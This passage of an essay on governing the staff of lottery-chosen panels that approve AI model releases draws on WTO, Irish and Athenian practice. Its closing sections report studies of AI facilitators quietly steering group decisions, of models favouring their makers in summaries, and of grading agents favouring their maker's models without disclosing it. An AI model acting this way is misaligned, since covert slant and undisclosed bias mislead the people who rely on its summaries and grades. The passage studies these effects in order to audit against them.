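Some scholars worry that Chairs influence the recommendations through their choice of experts. Others think that relying on civil servants discourages new methods, so each assembly copies the last. The OECD recommends that an assembly be run by a team at arm's length from the authority that commissions it. Ireland's arrangement fits poorly with that advice, because the government commissions the assembly and the head of the government chooses its leaders. Civil servants told Saintraint and a colleague that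 the civil service already runs core public institutions, so letting it run assemblies should not be controversial. Ireland also has no specialist organisers of its own, and hiring British ones would be politically sensitive.

The organisers' influence has often helped members. Successive Chairs and Secretaries persuaded the government to pay members and, for topics outside the constitution, to invite all residents, not just citizens. They also brought the lottery in-house to make it more robust and added an advisory group of people with direct experience of the subject. Saintraint also sees a risk in losing such staff, because the current government has chosen not to convene an assembly and the organisers' knowledge could be lost as they move to other jobs.

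This evidence shows who holds influence, but not how much that influence changes the recommendations. Saintraint does not report what the same members would have recommended under another Chair or after hearing other experts. The interviews from East Belgium, where council members said they often followed the permanent staff, have the same limitation. Another limitation is that Irish assemblies only advise. If a panel's decision were binding, a government that wanted to attract AI companies would have a stronger reason to appoint a sympathetic Secretary.

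### Three levels of control

When people complain that the staff really decide, they may mean that staff write the text, shape the options or fix the outcome.

There is strong evidence that staff wrote the text for WTO panels between 1995 and 2005. Two different methods support this conclusion, and even Kuijper, who rejects most of the criticism, says that insiders already knew it. No comparable analysis seems to exist for citizens' assemblies.

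There is also good evidence that staff and organisers can shape the options. WTO staff write the issues papers and draft the questions, and the Chairs of Irish assemblies influence which experts members hear. But nobody has measured how often a different paper or expert would have changed the result. The effect could be large in close cases and negligible where most members already agree.

Staff control the outcome if they get the result they want even when properly informed members would have chosen another. The evidence, mainly accusations such as the Appellate Body chair's, does not establish that this happens, and analysis of writing style cannot settle the matter. No one can rule it out at the WTO either, because the issues papers and deliberations are secret. The designers of a release scheme should expect staff to write the reasons unless the rules prevent it, and to have some influence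 on the options whatever the rules. They should treat staff control of the outcome as a possibility to test for.

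## Limiting the secretariat and testing who decides

Ancient Athens also filled most public offices by lot, usually for a year, so other people had to know where the records were and how to do the work. The city gave its clerks narrow duties and short terms, and left much of the permanent work to slaves.

### Clerks and public slaves in Athens

Aristotle's description of the Athenian constitution lists three clerks. One, chosen by lot, kept the decrees of the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, and checked copies of other official papers. Another, also chosen by lot, checked copies of the laws. The third, whom the Assembly elected, only read documents aloud. Athens had once elected the first clerk too, choosing distinguished and trusted men. Choosing clerks by lot and replacing them every year made it hard for them to become powerful, but it also meant they were new to the job.

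In Athens, public slaves supplied the experience. The historian Paulin Ismard estimates that the city had 1,000 to 2,000 of them, alongside 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens, according to a review of his book by Hunt (2016), *Paulin Ismard*. The slaves kept accounts, found old decrees in the archive and detected counterfeit coins. Ismard argues that citizens could govern directly because the experts were outsiders who could not turn their knowledge into power. Demont (2015), in *L’esclave-expert et le citoyen*, writes that Athens honoured these slaves but gave them no power to decide.

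Athens used public slaves to maintain an institutional memory that outlasted its officials, without creating a class of administrators who could rival the citizens. The city bought these slaves on the market and could have them whipped, though they had more property rights than privately owned slaves. This was cruel, and people who fear punishment are also less likely to warn their masters of a mistake.

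Slavery does not fully explain why these experts had little power. Hunt mentions slaves who ran the administration for Greek tyrants and held considerable power. Hunt also thinks Ismard overstates how much Athens differed from modern politics, since the statesman Pericles used detailed knowledge of the city's money and manpower to argue for his policies.

Athens also made officials do much of their work in public. The officials who received state payments recorded them in front of the Council. The next day they read out how they had divided the money and asked whether anyone knew of wrongdoing. Citizens could also challenge a new law if its text had not been publicly displayed beforehand (Sickinger 1999, *Literacy, Documents, and Archives in the Ancient Athenian Democracy*). A release scheme can copy Athens's divided duties, short terms and public records without its use of slaves.

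### Rules for the staff

#### Separate teams

One team can compile the evidence, another can search the register for precedents, and a third can help panel members write their reasons. An employee who believes that filters usually work could then slant the account of the tests, but could not also choose which past approvals the panel reads.

The separation is weak if one manager controls all three teams' promotions, and a small secretariat may not have enough people for it. Separating the teams can also cause mistakes. For example, the precedent team might present two releases as similar because it does not know that the evidence team has found a change in the safeguards. Teams should therefore be able to correct one another's facts, but in writing, so that others can see what they said.

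#### Opposing briefs

Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, proposes a legislature made up of several bodies, most of them chosen by lot. "Policy juries" of perhaps 400 citizens make the final decisions. They hear the cases for and against a bill, then vote in secret without discussing it. A release panel would still discuss the release, but it could use the opposing presentations. The developer would write the case for approval, and an independent team paid by the scheme would write the case against.

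In ancient Athens, if someone appealed against an arbitrator's decision, the arbitrator sealed each side's evidence in its own urn, and the jury could consider nothing else. Closing the dossier in the same way would stop staff from introducing a technical argument that the developer had no chance to answer. The rule would need an exception for new evidence of danger, with time for both sides to respond.

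Opposing briefs can mislead when the sides are unequal. The developer knows the model better and may have more money, while a team that must always argue for refusal will sometimes make a weak objection look serious. Bouricius points out that a presenter's charm or status can matter too. Having the same staff present both sides would reduce this problem but let the bureaucracy steer the jury. Assigning outside presenters by lot would be safer.

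#### No staff recommendation

Staff can report what the tests found without saying whether the panel should approve the release. This removes the most obvious cue for members who feel unqualified to judge. However, staff can still convey a preference through the order and emphasis of the dossier, and members may ask staff informally for their opinion. A rule against recommendations should not stop staff from warning about a danger. They should send the warning in writing to the panel and both sides at the same time.

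#### Members write first

If members write the reasons themselves, staff cannot choose the argument that later panels will follow. But tired members may hand over a rough draft for someone else to tidy up. The scheme should publish both the members' draft and the final text, so that anyone can see whether the edits changed the meaning.

#### Published staff papers

The WTO keeps its staff's issues papers secret even from the governments in a dispute. A release scheme should instead give every staff paper to both sides before the hearing, then publish it with any hazardous details removed. As in Athens, breaking the rule should have consequences, so the developer should be able to ask for a new hearing if the panel saw a paper that the developer did not.

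Claussen notes that some users of international tribunals value secrecy, and thinks that staff need some anonymity to do their work. The scheme could publish staff papers without the writers' names. A harder problem is that staff may give the important advice orally if they know their papers will be published. Recording their meetings with the panel would capture some of that advice.

#### Fixed terms for staff

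Fixed terms limit how much more experience the staff can have than the panel. If employees serve for five years, a fifth of them leave each year, and the scheme makes 12 decisions a year, the average employee will have seen about 30 decisions and nobody will have seen more than 60. Shorter terms would reduce the staff's advantage further, but the scheme would lose some of the memory that it needs a secretariat to keep.

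People who know they must leave will also think about their next job, which could be with a developer. The scheme could bar them from working for applicants for two years afterwards, though this would put off some good candidates.

#### Asking less of the panel

Bagg, who sees lotteries mainly as a protection against corruption, doubts that rules can make a long briefing safe. Any thorough education gives facilitators and well-placed insiders many chances to manipulate the people they teach. Bagg would instead ask randomly selected citizens narrow questions that need little preparation.

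Leaving technical findings to specialists would partly follow this advice. But members who spend less time on a case must rely more on the dossier, so narrow questions protect a panel only if the staff do not control the dossier alone.

### A citizen body to oversee the staff

The panels cannot enforce these rules themselves because each soon disbands. Bouricius would give the job to an Oversight Council, chosen by lot, which would deal only with the performance and fairness of staff, not with policy. It would rule on complaints about biased presentations and would probably hire and fire the staff who serve the other bodies. A separate Rules Council, also chosen by lot, would set the procedures. Its members could not know which future bills a rule would help, so they would have little reason to bias it.

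Bouricius thinks one council could do both jobs in a single town. One should also be enough for a scheme that makes a dozen decisions a year. The citizens who adopt the list of questions and factors could also oversee the staff, as long as they never vote on a release.

Bouricius rejects the alternative of giving each member a personal assistant, because legislators' own staff spend much of their time on re-election. Citizens chosen by lot have no election to win, so that objection does not apply to them, but few of them would know whom to hire. Even trade experts make limited use of assistants. Claussen looked at six recent disputes under trade agreements outside the WTO and found that about half of the panellists had used them. Only one of the six reports explained what the assistants did.

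Nobody appears to have tried an oversight council of this kind. International tribunals rely on weaker controls, with governments setting the secretariats' budgets and helping to choose their leaders. Claussen finds that none of the secretariats has a particularly effective system of accountability, and suggests audits, compulsory training and written limits on what staff may do, but also warns that more supervision could add an inefficient layer of administration for which there may be little demand.

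The council could come to depend on the people it supervises. If the secretariat prepares the council's papers, it will choose which complaints look serious. The council therefore needs its own small budget for an outside auditor, and panel members, developers and campaigners should be able to complain to it directly. Because the council can also dismiss staff, employees who fear for their jobs may slant a dossier towards what it seems to want. It should dismiss people only for a documented breach of the rules or poor work, and never because a panel made an unpopular decision.

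### Testing who decides

The council can first check how often panels agree with the staff. Before each hearing, the staff would record the decision they favour in a sealed file that the panel never sees. Suppose 40 panels in a row make the decision the staff favoured. If the true rate of disagreement were d, the chance of 40 matches would be (1 − d)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when d is about 7%. So even unbroken agreement over more than three years is compatible with panels and staff differing on one release in 14.

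Agreement also does not show who persuaded whom. The panels may have followed the staff, the staff may have learned to predict the panels, or the evidence may have been clear to everyone. If both approve nearly every release, they will agree most of the time by chance.

An experiment can separate these explanations. The organisers give the same dossiers to two sets of panels, and one set also receives a staff recommendation to approve. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and p is their average, the number of panels needed in each group is about

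n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need 93 panels in each group. A scheme that holds 12 panels a year would take more than 15 years to hold all 186. A smaller test could be falsely reassuring, because with 20 panels in each group it would miss a shift of this size about three-quarters of the time.

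#### Making the test affordable

The organisers can instead have small mock panels review archived dossiers and compare members' individual votes. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for shared influences, a shift of about six percentage points in members' votes would raise approval by panels of 101 from 50% to 70%. Detecting that shift takes about 125 panels of 12 in each group. This requires more panels, but about 3,000 people instead of nearly 19,000.

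They can use even fewer panels by giving every panel a recommendation, to approve in one group and to refuse in the other. If the two recommendations have equal and opposite effects, the gap between the groups doubles, and about 32 panels of 12 people in each group are enough, or fewer than 800 people in total. Researchers already run experiments of this size. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions, with 46 groups of three people in each.

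A shift towards the staff's view can be reasonable, since the staff may know something useful. To find out, the organisers can use old dossiers in which later events exposed a mistake, and recommend the sound decision to some panels and the mistaken one to others. Panels are deferring to the staff if they follow both recommendations equally often, and learning from them if they follow only the sound one. The organisers should tell participants from the start that some of the material may be wrong, and tell them the truth afterwards.

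If the scheme bans recommendations, the council should test how much the secretariat can still influence panels by varying the order of the precedents, the choice of expert or the wording of the summary. The size of an effect may differ on a real panel, so the organisers should include a few of these comparisons in repeat-case audits.

### AI tools as staff

AI tools can summarise a dossier, search the register, draft reasons and prompt quiet members to speak. A tool that does a staff member's job can influence a panel in the same ways, so the same rules should apply. The tool should make no recommendation, and the scheme should publish the tool's instructions and everything it wrote for the panel. No single tool should handle the evidence, the precedents and the drafting.

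#### What the experiments found

Even a short summary can shift opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. AI summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page. Summaries that stressed harms also shifted support for policies, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it.

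A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation could greatly affect a divided panel's decision. If members' leanings follow a normal distribution and support starts at 50%, that shift raises support to about 60%. The chance that a panel of 101 approves a release would then rise from 50% to about 80%, even with the shared influences assumed above. The effect should be smaller on a panel that spends days hearing both sides, but nobody seems to have measured it in that setting.

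Longer exchanges with AI can change views too. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and AI models with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with one another. About 44% of the people who discussed the issues with a model said it had changed their views. The average changes resembled those in the polls. The polls had also reduced the divide between political parties, but there was no evidence that the AI conversations did.

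In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 879 people, in live groups of three, to divide real donations among charities. In an exploratory analysis, AI facilitators shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, felt more included and reported more trust in the process. A scheme therefore cannot rely on satisfaction surveys to detect steering.

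AI facilitation can also help groups decide well. Córdova and colleagues gave each member of a group different facts about three job candidates, so the group could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew. Without help, 32.6% of groups chose correctly. With an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, 56.5% did. But *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier experiment on a similar task with 1,475 people in 281 groups, found that neither human nor AI facilitators significantly changed the final decision. The tasks and the AI models differed, so the benefit may depend on both.

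Córdova's facilitator had no information about the candidates' qualities, which limited its ability to promote one of them. A release scheme can do the same, because a tool can track who has not spoken without access to the dossier.

Summarising and drafting are riskier jobs for AI. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. Panel members should therefore finish their own list of arguments before any tool suggests wording, then check that the tool's text includes them all.

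#### When the developer made the tool

Human staff can usually avoid working on a case that involves a former employer. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid with AI tools, including those used to search the register, because the tool's maker may be the applicant or a rival.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Their scores ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, where 1 would mean complete favouritism. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The biases are too small to notice in ordinary use, but a slight slant in every dossier could change close decisions.

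Bias can also affect how a tool scores test results. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled with an Anthropic model's name than to those labelled with an OpenAI model's name. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly did not disclose that the labels had influenced them. Telling them to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

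A scheme should never use an applicant's own model on that applicant's case. It should also hide company names from any tool that grades tests, and use models from two companies for summaries and drafts as well as for searches. Finke and Casper similarly advise journalists and researchers to use models from several companies, or none, on political topics. Landemore thinks that several models in dialogue could leave a useful record of their disagreements, but points out that a few companies would still control them all. Models may also share a bias. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with an international survey of values. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth.

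AI tools are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because the council can test them thousands of times. It can take an archived dossier, replace the developer's name with a rival's, and have the tool summarise each version repeatedly. Readers who do not know which name the tool saw can score how favourable each summary is. Invented dossiers are better for testing with famous models, because the tool might recognise a real dossier from its details. The council should repeat the test after every update to the tool, and no tool should change versions during a case.
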